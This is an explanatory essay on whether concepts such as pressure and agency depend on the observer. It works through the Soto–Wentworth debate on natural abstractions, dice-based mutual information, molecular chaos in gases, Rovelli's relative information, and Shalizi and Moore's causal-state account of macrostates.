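# Do concepts such as pressure and agency depend on the observer?

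## The question and the terms it needs

Pressure, the force a gas exerts on each unit of area of the walls around it, is a single number. A complete mechanical description of the same gas takes six numbers for every molecule, three for position and three for momentum, and a litre of ordinary air holds more than 10²² molecules. Engineers and weather forecasters ignore almost all of that detail and get good results using pressure, temperature and volume. It is less clear whether every observer of a gas would end up tracking pressure, or only creatures of roughly human size, with human senses and purposes. An *observer* here is any system, human or not, that measures, predicts or acts on another system. An *abstraction* is a summary that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest.

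In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Martín Soto (2024) asked whether pressure depends on the observer, then asked the same about agency, the property of acting in pursuit of goals. His post is a conversation with John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the mathematics of abstraction. Soto argued that pressure is useful to people because of what they care about and can sense, and that an observer who cared only about one particular molecule would have no use for it. Wentworth rejected that example, mainly because an observer's measurements narrow the choice of summaries before its goals play any role.

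Soto based his account of agency on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. On Soto's account, an agent is anything an observer finds it useful to predict this way. Observers with different goals, sensors or computing power would then disagree about which things are agents, without any of them necessarily being wrong.

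The bacterium *E. coli* shows why someone might want an account like this. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth describes how it finds sugar. A molecule on the cell's surface gains phosphate groups when it meets sugar and loses them at a steady rate, so the number of groups rises and falls with the sugar outside. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube. Biologists talk about the cell as if it gathered information and made decisions, but their models consist of chemical reactions with some feedback loops, and no term in the equations stands for a goal. Wentworth wants a way to get from the equations to the goal, whereas for Soto the goal enters when someone finds it useful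 to describe the cell as having one.

Wentworth himself holds the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, that many different kinds of minds, shaped by evolution or training in this physical world, will come to use roughly the same abstractions, and that these are mostly the ones people already use. His reason is that very little of the information in any small region of the world reaches regions far away, so a short summary can contain all the information that does. His example is a water bottle, which contains something like 10²⁴ particles, though about six numbers are enough to specify its position and orientation.

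Soto's claim and this hypothesis can both be true, because a concept might depend on the observer in principle and still be the same for nearly every observer that exists. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on which observers count. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what class of agents it covers, Wentworth said that his mathematics did not yet address the question. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) have since proved a narrower result in *Natural Latents*. If two observers already make the same predictions about the same measurements, then under certain conditions one observer's concept must be a function of the other's.

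### Two dice and their total

A red die and a blue die can land in 36 ways. Each result is a *microstate*, the complete state of the system for the purposes of the game, where the dice's position on the table doesn't matter. A listener who is told only the total can distinguish eleven cases, from 2 to 12. Each case is a *macrostate*, a set of microstates that an observer treats as the same. The macrostate "7" contains six microstates and the macrostate "2" contains one. The eleven macrostates form a *partition*, which means that they do not overlap and every microstate falls into one of them.

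The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) sets up a gas in the same way. Each microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, so the pressure cannot change unless some molecule's position or momentum changes. Swapping two molecules, however, changes the microstate without changing the pressure. The entry is less precise about where the macrostates come from. It describes them in terms of volume, temperature and other properties measurable, "loosely speaking, at human scales", and lists their origin among the fundamental questions of the subject. The dice show the difficulty, because the 36 results could be sorted by total, by the red die alone, by whether the two faces match, or in any of more than 10³⁰ other ways, and each of these is a valid partition.

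To compare partitions one needs a measure of how much knowing one thing tells an observer about another. *Mutual information* is that measure, in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Write $H(B)$ for the uncertainty about $B$, which is $-\sum p \log_2 p$ over its possible values, and $H(B \mid A)$ for the average uncertainty that remains once $A$ is known. Then

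$$I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A),$$

and it is zero when the two are independent. Take the total and the red die. Before the call, the listener's uncertainty about the red die is $\log_2 6$, or 2.585 bits. A call of "2" removes all of it. A call of "7" removes none, because all six red faces remain equally likely. Averaged over all the calls, 1.896 bits remain, so the mutual information is 0.69 bits. The same arithmetic for other pairs gives this:

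| What the observer learns | Bits about the total | Bits about the red die | Bits about whether the faces match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faces | 3.27 | 2.58 | 0.65 |
| The total | 3.27 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| The red die | 0.69 | 2.58 | 0 |
| Whether the total is even | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |

The first row gives the most that anyone could learn. A *summary statistic* for a stated question is a quantity that reaches that maximum, which means it keeps everything in the data that bears on the question, even if it loses other information. In a board game where a piece moves by the total, the total is a summary statistic for where the piece will land. If matching faces earn an extra turn, the total is not a summary statistic for whether the player goes again, because it carries less than half of the available information. Whether the total is even has no bearing on the red die, and Soto thought that pressure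 and the position of a single molecule were related in roughly this way.

The definition refers to data as well as a question. The total of two dice is a poor summary of the red one for someone who can see both. But if someone hears only the total, then the total is their data, and it trivially keeps all the information in that data about the red die, which is 0.69 bits. A stronger interest in the red die would not give them more information about it.

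### Four things an abstraction might depend on

The listener is limited by their sensors. An observer can't use a partition if they have no measurement that distinguishes its parts. For example, if a black-and-white photograph of the same dice shows red and blue as the same grey, the 36 results reduce to 21, because "red 1, blue 6" and "red 6, blue 1" now look alike.

Which distinctions are worth tracking can also depend on what an observer can control, even if what she sees and wants stays the same. Suppose a player sees both dice in colour, wants a high total, and may throw again. If she must rethrow both dice or neither, the two ways of making 7 from a 1 and a 6 are equivalent for her, and she loses nothing by tracking only the total. If she may rethrow only the red die, it matters which number is on it, because rethrowing a red 1 cannot lower her total and rethrowing a red 6 cannot raise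 it.

Physicists and philosophers often fail to distinguish sensing from control, perhaps because in ordinary life people can often push the things they can see. James Clerk Maxwell, one of the founders of the physics of heat, appealed to both. NYU lecture notes quote him as holding that the distinction between work and heat would vanish if human senses could follow molecules as easily as large bodies. (Work is energy transferred in an orderly way, as by a moving piston; heat is energy transferred through the disordered motion of molecules.) They also quote him as tying the second law of thermodynamics, which limits how much heat an engine can turn into work, to a limit on control: "we can never get hold of a single molecule".

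The philosopher of physics Wayne Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of $\Theta \Delta^{cs}$* (the symbols are Maxwell's shorthand for "thermo-dynamics"), argues that the variables that define a thermodynamic state are the ones a given theory treats as manipulable, such as the position of a piston, and that these need not be the ones an observer can see. For example, a speck jittering in a fluid is visible through a modest microscope and its position never settles down, yet the fluid may well be in thermodynamic equilibrium.

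Soto began with dependence on goals. Two players who see the same dice and have the same right to throw again can still need different summaries of them, because one wants to reach a particular square and the other wants matching faces.

The last of the four is computing power, which honest dice are too simple to illustrate. Suppose instead that a computer program generates the throws by applying a fixed rule to a hidden starting number. An observer with enough computing power could work back from a long run of results to the starting number and predict every later throw. To an observer with the same results and the same wish to predict, but less computing power, the throws would look like those of fair dice, and that observer would be right to summarise them by their odds.

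Myrvold gives a reason to doubt that limits on control are just limits on computing power, which would disappear for an observer who could skip summaries and calculate everything. Climate modellers treat greenhouse gas emissions as an input from outside the model. To find out how much of the observed warming comes from emissions, they have to vary the emissions and hold other inputs fixed. Even with a faster computer, they would still need a variable that they can set freely.

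In real observers, the four features affect one another. People with tools and patience build new sensors, and what a creature can sense has probably shaped what it wants. Still, a claim that some concept "depends on the observer" is hard to assess without knowing which of the four it is supposed to depend on. Below, a question is *observer-relative* if it has a definite answer only once someone specifies at least one of these features. An observer-relative question is also *means-relative* if its answer depends on which physical operations are available, whatever anyone believes.

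### Three senses of "not objective"

A second ambiguity concerns what follows if a concept does depend on the observer. People tend to conclude that it is "not objective", which can mean at least three things.

Whether a number is lucky varies with opinion, meaning that it depends only on what each person thinks. A gambler may think that 7 is lucky while her neighbour thinks it is not, and if the gambler changes her mind, 7 stops being lucky for her.

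Velocity depends on what it is measured relative to. A passenger asleep on a train has a velocity of zero relative to the carriage and perhaps 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Once someone specifies the reference, a radar gun can measure how fast he is moving, and his own view doesn't affect the result.

In another case, a die comes to rest leaning against a wall, and the players argue about whether it counts as a throw. They may agree on every physical fact, including the angle of the die, and still disagree because they have no common rule for the word "throw". They need to agree on a rule rather than measure the angle more carefully.

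Myrvold thinks people confuse the first two senses because they try to use one pair of words, "objective" and "subjective", for everything. An objective feature of a system is usually understood as one that cannot change unless the system's physical state changes. On his account, thermodynamic concepts fail that test because they are relative to a set of possible manipulations, so writers with only those two words call them subjective. He regards this as an error. Someone has to choose which variables to manipulate, but how the system responds is a matter of physics and can be measured. Robertson and Prunkl (2023) reach a similar view in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*. They examine the suggestion, made by Maxwell and the physicist E. T. Jaynes among others, that thermodynamics is centred on human beings, and conclude that the arguments for it support only a dependence on resources, without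 the "subjective gloss".

Goals are harder to classify. They belong to minds, or at least to things that people describe as having minds, which suggests the first sense of dependence. But once a goal is fixed, we can calculate how well a summary serves it. A player who wants to know whether the faces match, but learns only the total, gets 0.30 of a possible 0.65 bits, even if she is sure that the total tells her everything. She can therefore be wrong about which abstraction serves her goal. At least for dice, then, dependence on goals seems more like the dependence found in velocity than in luck.

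The third sense is a real concern for agency. Two people who disagree about whether *E. coli* is an agent might disagree about its chemistry, or about whether talk of goals helps anyone predict it. They might also agree on all of that and mean different things by "agent". Soto's account involves two of the senses. Whether it is useful to treat something as having intentions depends on who is predicting, much as velocity depends on a frame of reference, but calling a thing an agent whenever treating it that way is useful is a proposal about a word. Wentworth also calls an agent an abstraction, and he grants that no physically fundamental barrier separates an agent from its surroundings. But he expects agency to turn out to be a clean mathematical concept, as information did once Claude Shannon had found the right definitions.

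The following cases vary one kind of dependence at a time, as far as possible, starting with a box of gas and an observer with an unusual goal.

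## A gas in a box and an observer who cares about one particle

### What a pressure reading averages over

Suppose a cubic box contains a single molecule of mass $m$, which moves back and forth between the left and right walls at speed $v_x$. Each time it hits the right wall its momentum reverses, so the wall receives $2mv_x$. If the box has side $L$, the molecule returns after $2L/v_x$. The average force on the wall is therefore $mv_x^2/L$. Dividing by the wall's area gives $mv_x^2/V$, where $V$ is the volume of the box, and for many molecules the contributions add up:

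$$P = \frac{m}{V}\sum_j v_{x,j}^2 .$$

*The role of integrability in Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou-like models* (2025) derives pressure in roughly this way and stresses that it is an average over time. A molecule exerts force on the wall only when it hits, so its push is a series of spikes. A measurement gives a steady value only if it lasts long enough to cover many hits, much as a thermometer needs time to give a correct body temperature.

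The wall also has to be large enough for the gauge to average over many molecular hits. At 0 °C and atmospheric pressure, about 3 × 10²³ molecules strike each square centimetre every second. If a gauge has a face of that size and responds in a millisecond, the randomness of the hits changes its reading by less than one part in 10 billion. A patch of wall 10 nanometres on each side, responding in a nanosecond, receives about 300 hits, and its readings vary by 6 or 7%. If it responded in 10 picoseconds, it would register about three hits at a time. In general, for a dilute gas, the variance of the reading is inversely proportional to the averaging time multiplied by the area of the probe (Hiura and Sasa, 2018, *How does pressure fluctuate in equilibrium?*).

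Even a perfect gauge would find some fluctuation, because a small parcel of gas inside a larger one keeps exchanging energy with its surroundings. Hiura and Sasa reconstruct a standard formula for this from Landau and Lifshitz's textbook. For an ideal gas, one whose molecules take up no room and don't attract each other, it gives a relative fluctuation of $\sqrt{\gamma/N}$, where $N$ is the number of molecules in the parcel and $\gamma$ is a constant, about 1.4 for air. A cubic centimetre of air at 0 °C holds 2.7 × 10¹⁹ molecules, so its pressure fluctuates by about 2 parts in 10 billion. A cube 10 nanometres across holds about 27 molecules, and there the figure is about 20%. (The formula assumes a parcel large enough for surface effects not to matter, so the second number is rough.)

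Pressure therefore depends somewhat on the observer's sensors, since an observer 10 nanometres wide that reacts in picoseconds would feel individual molecular collisions. But the dependence is weak over a very wide range of sensor sizes and response times. A gauge one micrometre across that responds in a microsecond agrees with a much larger and slower one to within about two parts in 100,000.

### The argument about one molecule

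In the exchange he published in February 2024, Soto said that people have a use for pressure because they are large-scale patterns themselves. Wentworth replied that pressure would be useful even to an observer who cared about only one particle, at least if she wanted to predict its later position from earlier data on the same gas. In his view, pressure, volume and temperature summarise, to a very good approximation, everything in the gas's earlier state that bears on its later state, as long as the two are not too close together in time. The later state includes the particle's position, so the same three numbers summarise whatever bears on that too. He allowed an exception for someone who cares about, say, the tenth most significant binary digit of the position. Nothing they measure will help them predict that digit, so they need no summary.

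Soto did not accept this. All the particles in the gas behave alike, so learning the pressure leaves any one of them as likely to be in one place as in another. In the terms used for the dice, the mutual information between the pressure and the particle's position is zero. The particle's position is part of the microstate, but Soto was asking which macrostates to track, and sorting microstates by pressure does not help someone who wants to sort them by that position.

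Wentworth answered that "you don't get to pick which macrostates to track". An observer's measurements determine which distinctions she can make, and after that she can only discard some of them. Measurements have limited precision and a gas is *chaotic*, meaning tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. He argued that after a significant time she cannot predict the particle's position any better than she could from pressure, volume and temperature, unless her first measurements were extraordinarily precise.

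Soto then restated the position in terms of $S$, the set of partitions that an observer's senses allow. A natural abstraction is a summary that keeps almost all the information in $S$. Observers with different receptors have a different $S$, and so perhaps different natural abstractions. Their goals also matter if the definition only requires the summary to cover what bears on some variable the observer cares about, rather than the whole of $S$. An observer cannot track a variable that cannot be worked out from $S$, even if its goal depends on doing so. Soto thought evolution would make such goals rare, because machinery for pursuing them would serve no purpose. Wentworth agreed with all of this, and separately thought that observers with sufficiently general goals would converge on similar abstractions anyway.

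### How fast a small error grows

Much of this agreement rests on chaos, and a short calculation gives an idea of how strong the chaos is. A molecule in ordinary air travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, a distance that physicists call the mean free path, $\ell$. The diameter $d$ of a nitrogen molecule is about 0.37 nanometres. Suppose the molecule's direction is wrong by a tiny angle $\Delta\theta$. When it reaches the next molecule it is off to one side by $\ell\,\Delta\theta$. Since molecules are (roughly) round, hitting one off-centre by that amount tilts the line between the two centres by about $\ell\,\Delta\theta/d$, and the rebound is off by at least as much. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by about $\ell/d$, which is nearly 200:

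$$\Delta_n \approx \Delta_0 \left(\frac{\ell}{d}\right)^n .$$

An error in position of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ metres grows by a factor of about 4 × 10⁹⁰, to the diameter of a molecule, within 40 collisions. A molecule in air collides about every 0.15 nanoseconds, so this takes about six nanoseconds, after which the error determines which molecules collide. More precise measurements hardly help, because another 23 decimal places would extend the forecast by only ten collisions, or 1.5 nanoseconds.

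The physicist N. S. Krylov obtained the same kind of estimate, and *Largest Lyapunov Exponent for Many Particle Systems at Low Densities*, by van Zon, van Beijeren and Dellago, extends it to a gas in which every molecule is moving. When two molecules collide, both leave with an error based on the larger of the two they arrived with. The paper's model gives each molecule a counter for the number of times its error has been enlarged. At a collision, both counters are set to one more than the higher of the two. In a large, thin gas the counters rise about 4.3 times as fast as they would if each molecule counted only its own collisions, and simulations of hard spheres and disks matched the model. So 40 enlargements would take closer to ten collision times than to 40.

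In a related argument from 1914, the French mathematician Émile Borel claimed that moving a gram of matter by a centimetre, somewhere far outside the solar system, would change the gravitational pull on a gas on Earth enough to give its molecules completely different paths within a second. (The change in gravity would take years to arrive, but the argument holds once it does.) With the gram four light years away, the extra displacement of a nitrogen molecule between two collisions is about 10⁻⁸⁵ metres, which grows to molecular size after about 33 collisions. However, only the difference in pull between neighbouring molecules matters, because a pull that moved them all equally would not change which of them collide. Correcting for this reduces the initial displacement to around 10⁻¹⁰⁸ metres and adds only about ten collisions.

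In a note on a Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory website, Hammett quotes a more extreme version from a textbook exercise by T. Padmanabhan, in which the gravity of one electron at the edge of the universe completely changes the paths of air molecules after about 60 collisions. Hammett adds that butterflies flapping their wings cannot make it snow in New York in July, though they might move the rain from the 30th to the 28th. Similarly, the distant electron changes which molecules hit a pressure gauge without noticeably changing the reading.

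A distance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ metres is not physically meaningful here, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely a molecule can have both a position and a momentum. *How does the evolution become irreversible?* puts the limit for an air molecule at about two decimal places. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) includes quantum uncertainty in the billiard calculation to estimate how many collisions it takes before there is real doubt about which ball takes part in the next one. It argues that all the randomness in ordinary collections of molecules has a quantum origin. For nitrogen at room temperature, about one collision is enough to create that doubt. Even a molecule aimed as precisely as quantum mechanics permits will have a sideways spread of about 0.6 nanometres after one mean free path, which is more than its diameter.

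This makes Wentworth's second answer stronger than it first looks. He appealed to the observer's limited precision, and better instruments would barely change what the observer can predict. For a gas at ordinary density, no instrument could measure the present state precisely enough to predict the order of a molecule's collisions more than a few steps ahead, and more computing power would not help. *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that even a superintelligence would make the same predictions about the gas as a human scientist. Both would track the quantities that collisions conserve, mainly the total energy, and treat everything else as random.

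In an isolated box of argon, where each molecule is a single atom, pressure is very nearly two-thirds of the total kinetic energy divided by the volume. Collisions transfer energy between atoms without changing the total, so an error in estimating the total does not grow, and pressure remains predictable. An alien physicist might well track energy, volume and the number of atoms without ever defining pressure. She could still calculate pressure and temperature from those three quantities, so she would be grouping the microstates in the same way as a human physicist.

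The post also gives a reason to think that such lasting quantities are unusual. Imagine a rule that turns a million binary digits into one, with the output for each possible input chosen by a coin flip. Someone who knows the rule and all but 50 of the input digits has less than a thousandth of a trillionth of a bit of information about the output. Most possible rules are like this, so quantities that someone can predict without knowing the whole input, such as a gas's energy, are exceptions.

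All this assumes that the molecules collide with one another. At less than a ten-millionth of atmospheric pressure, the mean free path is over a metre, so in a box one metre across most molecules fly from wall to wall without hitting another. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds* noted that the motion is then no longer chaotic, and another added that this depends on the shape of the container. It is true for a rectangular box with perfectly smooth walls, where each molecule keeps its sideways speed indefinitely and errors grow only in proportion to time. After 20 seconds, quantum uncertainty may have blurred a molecule's position by less than a millimetre, so someone who cared about one molecule could calculate its path. Pressure would also be a worse summary of the gas, because the gas may push differently on the left and right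 walls than on the floor and ceiling.

### What the one-molecule observer can use

In ordinary air, if a very long time passes between the measurement and the moment when the observer wants to know where her molecule is, her data contain essentially nothing about its position. When the data contain nothing relevant to a question, every quantity is a summary statistic for it, including the pressure and the serial number on the gauge. The loophole that Wentworth allowed for the tenth digit of the position therefore also covers the leading digits. The observer needs to know the shape of the box, because that limits where the molecule can be, but she can ignore the pressure. Wentworth's first reply was true as he stated it, but it gives her no reason to measure pressure, and Soto was right on this point.

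Over shorter times the position is more predictable than the chaos calculation suggests. In 20 seconds a molecule in air goes through about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, but its steps mostly cancel out. One participant in the *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds* discussion estimated that it ends up only about 3 centimetres away. In a box a metre across, an observer who knew where the molecule was 20 seconds ago still has a good idea of where it is, even though the order of its collisions became unpredictable within nanoseconds. The distance grows with the square root of time, so in still air the molecule would take about six hours to get a metre from its starting point. Until then, the molecule's last known position helps her predict where it is, and pressure, volume and temperature leave that information out. Wentworth's condition that the two times must not be too close together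 therefore requires a gap of hours for this question.

*The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth's general result about information passing through many layers, has the same limitation. When he applies it to a gas, each layer is a snapshot of all the molecules at one moment. Only information that passes perfectly from layer to layer, such as the total energy, survives in the limit of many layers. The theorem is about that limit, so it may not apply to an observer who wants to find a molecule after only a short time.

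Pressure does become useful to her in the meantime. The same participant put the distance at about 20 centimetres if the box holds only one mole of gas, which at room temperature means a pressure of about a fortieth of an atmosphere. If she knows where the molecule was, she can use the pressure and temperature to work out how widely to search. Soto's symmetry argument shows that pressure alone carries no information about the molecule's position, but here it adds quite a lot to what she already knows.

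Caring about a single molecule does not by itself make the usual variables useless. It also matters which fact about the molecule she wants. The usual variables don't help her predict its position after a long wait, but they are close to the best anyone can do for its speed. Its earlier speed stops being relevant after a handful of collisions, and temperature gives her the odds of each possible speed, with an average of about 470 metres per second for nitrogen at 20 °C.

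The original question in that discussion was whether someone could predict which half of the box would contain more atoms after 20 seconds if they knew the position and velocity of every atom, apart from an uncertainty of a tenth of a nanometre in one atom's position. Some thought it hopeless. Others pointed out that standing sound waves might last for seconds and carry some information forward. They did not settle the question, but sound waves do outlast a few collisions, so the usual three variables are not the only ones that do.

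### Who or what picks the variables

The physicist Carlo Rovelli takes choice out of the description of a gas in a different way. In *Relative information at the foundation of physics* (2013), he says he thinks the Sun would be hot even if people didn't choose to describe it coarsely. Suppose a gas interacts with a second system that responds only to its volume, total energy and pressure, such as a thermometer together with a spring holding a piston. What happens between the two then depends only on those three variables of the gas, whether or not anyone is watching. The physical connection between the systems, which physicists call the *coupling*, determines which variables are relevant.

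Rovelli says the two systems have *relative information* about each other, in Claude Shannon's sense, which involves no mind. One system has information about another if some physical constraint rules out certain combinations of their states. If two switches are wired so that they are always both up or both down, they have two possible joint states instead of four, and each carries one bit about the other. A piston carries information about a gas in the same way.

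Rovelli's other example is a box of balls, each of them black or white and also either charged or neutral. In one arrangement the white balls are on the left and the black ones on the right, with the charges mixed. In another the charged balls are on the left and the neutral ones on the right, with the colours mixed. Someone with normal sight sees order in the first arrangement, while a colour-blind person with an electrometer, which detects charge, finds it in the second. Rovelli thinks both are right, because order here is a relation between the balls and whatever interacts with them. Order depends on the observer in the same way velocity does, since each person could borrow the other's equipment and get the other's result.

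On this view, caring about a molecule makes no physical difference by itself. If Soto's observer has only a gauge and a thermometer, the gas affects her in the same way whatever she wants. If she attaches a fluorescent tag to the molecule and points a microscope at it, the molecule's position then affects her camera, so it becomes a relevant variable, as pressure is for the piston. Someone still has to decide to build the microscope, so choice enters where Myrvold put it, in what people connect or manipulate, and physics determines what follows. Rovelli's piston is also an idealisation. A piston 10 nanometres wide would jitter as the number and force of molecular collisions varied, and its motion would depend on much more than the three variables.

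Rovelli extends the idea to objects and living things. He thinks something is an object only in relation to something else that interacts with it. He describes organisms as systems that selection has led to persist by using information about the outside world. He thinks their purposes come from the structure that selection produced and do not explain it. He therefore treats agency, like pressure, as a relation between physical systems, without asking whether anyone finds it useful to describe a system as having goals.

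A commenter on Soto's post also thought that Soto had overstated the observer's role. The commenter wrote that the world constrains which abstractions work well, though people who learn that macrostates are relative to perception sometimes conclude that any set works equally well. As an example of a poor abstraction, the commenter borrowed Dennett's "center point of America", which has half the population on each side. Anyone can calculate this point, but it is a poor guide to anything else. The commenter thought that pressure, by contrast, has such wide effects that minds drawn at random from all possible minds would very likely arrive at it if they tried to model the world.

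Soto replied that nobody denies that the territory shapes the maps. Two very different maps could still be equally useful in some world, and it takes an argument to show that ours is not such a world. He also thought that "wide effects" was circular. For any partition, however odd, one can construct as many others that it affects as one can for pressure, so counting effects favours pressure only if some effects already matter more than others.

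The counting argument works if every partition has equal standing, but the physics of a gas gives reasons to treat them differently. One valid partition of the microstates depends on whether the number of molecules in the left half of a box is odd or even. In a one-centimetre box of air, the answer changes more than 10²³ times a second, and no plausible device could respond to it. Most of the partitions Soto counts are probably like this one in that they do not last and nothing couples to them, whatever anyone's goals are. Pressure easily meets both conditions, since it lasts and other things couple to it. The position of a tagged molecule in a large box also meets them, for a few hours and for someone with the right microscope.

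## A cubic centimetre of argon: from measurements to macrostates

Soto's final definition required a summary that keeps almost all the information an observer's senses allow. Taken literally, this means keeping almost all the tiny fluctuations that a sensitive gauge shows when read a thousand times a second, though most will never matter to anyone. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, a paper they began in 2000, Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore proposed keeping only the part of the record that helps to predict later readings. They consider macrostates subjective in one respect, because observers choose what to measure and predict. But once observers have chosen, the system's dynamics alone determine which microstates belong together.

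Their proposal is meant to solve a problem with the usual definition, which treats a macrostate as the set of microstates that share the values of a few large-scale variables. If people merely happen to measure those variables, it is odd that the variables determine how much work an engine can do. If physics alone determines which variables to use, there should be one correct set, yet physicists successfully describe the same gas at several levels. Thermodynamics uses totals and averages for the whole gas. Hydrodynamics uses the density of mass, energy and momentum at each place, so a single thermodynamic macrostate contains many hydrodynamic ones. A third, still finer description gives the number of molecules near each position and velocity.

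### From readings to causal states

The observer first chooses an instrument. Each possible reading corresponds to the set of microstates that would produce it, so choosing an instrument also means choosing a partition of the microstates. She takes readings at regular intervals and records them. Her *history* at any moment is the record so far, and the *future* is the series of readings still to come.

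Suppose she measures the position of a ball once a second as it rolls along a track at constant speed. The latest reading is 3 metres. If the one before was 2 metres, the next will be 4, and if the one before was 4, the next will be 2. She therefore needs both of the last two readings to predict the next one, and earlier readings add nothing.

Shalizi and Moore put two histories in the same group if they give the same probability to every possible future. If $\overleftarrow{s}$ and $\overleftarrow{s}'$ are histories and $\overrightarrow{s}$ is a future, the rule is

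$$\overleftarrow{s} \sim \overleftarrow{s}' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \Pr(\overrightarrow{s} \mid \overleftarrow{s}) = \Pr(\overrightarrow{s} \mid \overleftarrow{s}') \ \text{ for every } \overrightarrow{s}.$$

Each group is a *causal state*. For the ball, the causal state consists of the last two readings, or equivalently the position and the velocity. The observer had no instrument for velocity, but she needed it to predict positions, and she could work it out from her record. (The name "causal" promises slightly too much, since the definition uses only probabilities and does not cover what would happen if someone pushed the ball.)

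Correct predictions alone would be too weak a requirement. An observer could put every microstate into one macrostate called "gas", and her prediction that the next reading will also be "gas" would never fail. Shalizi and Moore therefore require a summary $R$ of the history to have as much mutual information with the future as the whole history has:

$$I(\overrightarrow{s}; R) = I(\overrightarrow{s}; \overleftarrow{s}).$$

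Many summaries pass this test, including the complete record, and the causal states are the coarsest that do. A summary that grouped together two histories with different odds for the future would lose information about the future and fail. So each group in a passing summary must lie entirely inside one causal state, and the summary must be either the causal states themselves or a finer division of them. Shalizi and Crutchfield formally prove that the causal states are minimal and unique in *Computational Mechanics*. In the terms used for the dice, a causal state is a summary statistic for future readings that contains nothing superfluous.

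Once the observer knows the present causal state, her earlier readings do not improve her predictions. A process with this property is a *Markov process*, and Shalizi and Moore require a good set of macrostates to form one. This requirement concerns how the system changes over time. *Macroscopic states and operations* (Bai, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) does not use it, and defines macroscopic states as those that someone could infer from macroscopic measurements alone.

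### What an observer can find out about her variables

For an ideal gas near equilibrium, readings of pressure, volume and temperature are already causal states. Shalizi and Moore use this as their example of an observer who doesn't need to change the variables she starts with. She could just as well start with temperature and entropy, because for a fixed number of molecules they group the microstates exactly as pressure and volume do.

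A magnet is less simple because iron stays partly magnetised after the magnetic field around it is switched off, which physicists call *hysteresis*. Two pieces of iron in the same field can therefore respond differently when the field changes, depending on the fields they were in before. To predict the response, an observer has to know the present field and either keep a record of the earlier ones or measure the iron's magnetisation.

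Often more than one variable would fill such a gap. If an observer knows the pressure and volume of an ideal gas but not how much gas there is, she can complete the description by measuring the temperature or by counting the molecules. Pressure times volume is proportional to the number of molecules times the temperature, so she can calculate either from the other. Shalizi and Moore prove that every minimal completing variable adds the same number of bits to what the observer already knows. Their result doesn't guarantee that she can measure any of them, and if she can't, she has to go on using histories.

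Sometimes the observer has recorded too much. In a nematic liquid crystal, the kind of material in many display screens, rod-shaped molecules tend to line up, and a variable called the director gives their average direction. Turning a rod end over end makes no physical difference, so "up" and "down" are the same director. If an observer didn't know this and recorded the director as an arrow, the arrowhead would point one way or the other at random. Her predictions would be just as good if she ignored the arrowhead, so the causal states merge the two directions. An observer can also record a distinction that doesn't improve her predictions while leaving out a variable she needs.

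As an extreme case, suppose someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, and the gas exchanges heat with its surroundings. Past readings then don't help predict future ones. Every history gives the same probabilities, so there is only one causal state, and it contains every microstate. If the gas were in a perfectly insulated, rigid container, its energy would stay constant, and one reading would be enough to predict it forever.

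For the observer who cared about one molecule, the causal states also depend on the time step. They have to include the molecule's last position if she records it every second, but she has only one causal state if she records it once a week.

### How much of a description is useful later

Shalizi and Moore compare a gas's macrostates with its microstates using a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, with a fixed number of atoms. The gas's total energy still fluctuates slightly, and they calculate that specifying it takes 33.3 bits, enough to distinguish about 10 billion equally likely values. Over a millisecond, 4.4 bits of new uncertainty appear, so knowing the present energy provides the other 28.9 bits needed to specify the energy a millisecond later.

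They define the *predictive efficiency* of a description as the fraction of the information in it that bears on the future:

$$\text{predictive efficiency} = \frac{\text{bits the present state gives about the future}}{\text{bits needed to specify the present state}}.$$

Efficiency ranges from 0, when none of the description is useful for prediction, to 1, when all of it is. For the argon's energy, the efficiency is 28.9/33.3, or 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes about 25 bits per atom, and half of that information is useless after a nanosecond.

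| | Total energy | Microstate |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to specify it | 33.3 | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Time step | 1 millisecond | 1 nanosecond |
| New uncertainty per step, in bits | 4.4 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Bits about the next step | 28.9 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Predictive efficiency | 0.87 | 0.5 |

The two efficiencies are for very different time steps. The microstate's step is a millionth as long as the energy's, which favours the microstate. Shalizi and Moore add that the energy's efficiency would be almost 1 over a nanosecond, and the microstate's almost 0 over a millisecond. The microstate's efficiency falls quickly because small errors grow so fast in a gas. At the rate in the table, it would be about 0.95 over a tenth of a nanosecond and would reach zero after two nanoseconds.

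The figure of 0.87 is less certain than the difference in time scales. Energy varies continuously, so the number of bits depends on the smallest energy difference the observer counts. Doubling that difference would lower both the 33.3 and the 4.4 by one bit and raise the efficiency to 0.89. The 4.4 bits also look too low for a gas that exchanges heat with its surroundings. They correspond to an energy that changes by about five of the smallest steps in a millisecond, when its typical fluctuation is over two billion steps. A random walk at that pace would take around ten million years to cover that many steps, whereas heat spreads through a centimetre of argon in less than a second. With realistic heat exchange and the same smallest step, the efficiency over a millisecond would be far below 0.87. But the energy would still help with prediction for a substantial fraction of a second, roughly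 a hundred million times as long as the microstate does.

Shalizi and Moore define one description as *emerging* from another if it is a coarser version of the other and has a higher predictive efficiency. Discarding detail does not guarantee higher efficiency. Whether the number of atoms in the left half of the box is odd or even takes only one bit to specify, but that bit does not help predict any later reading.

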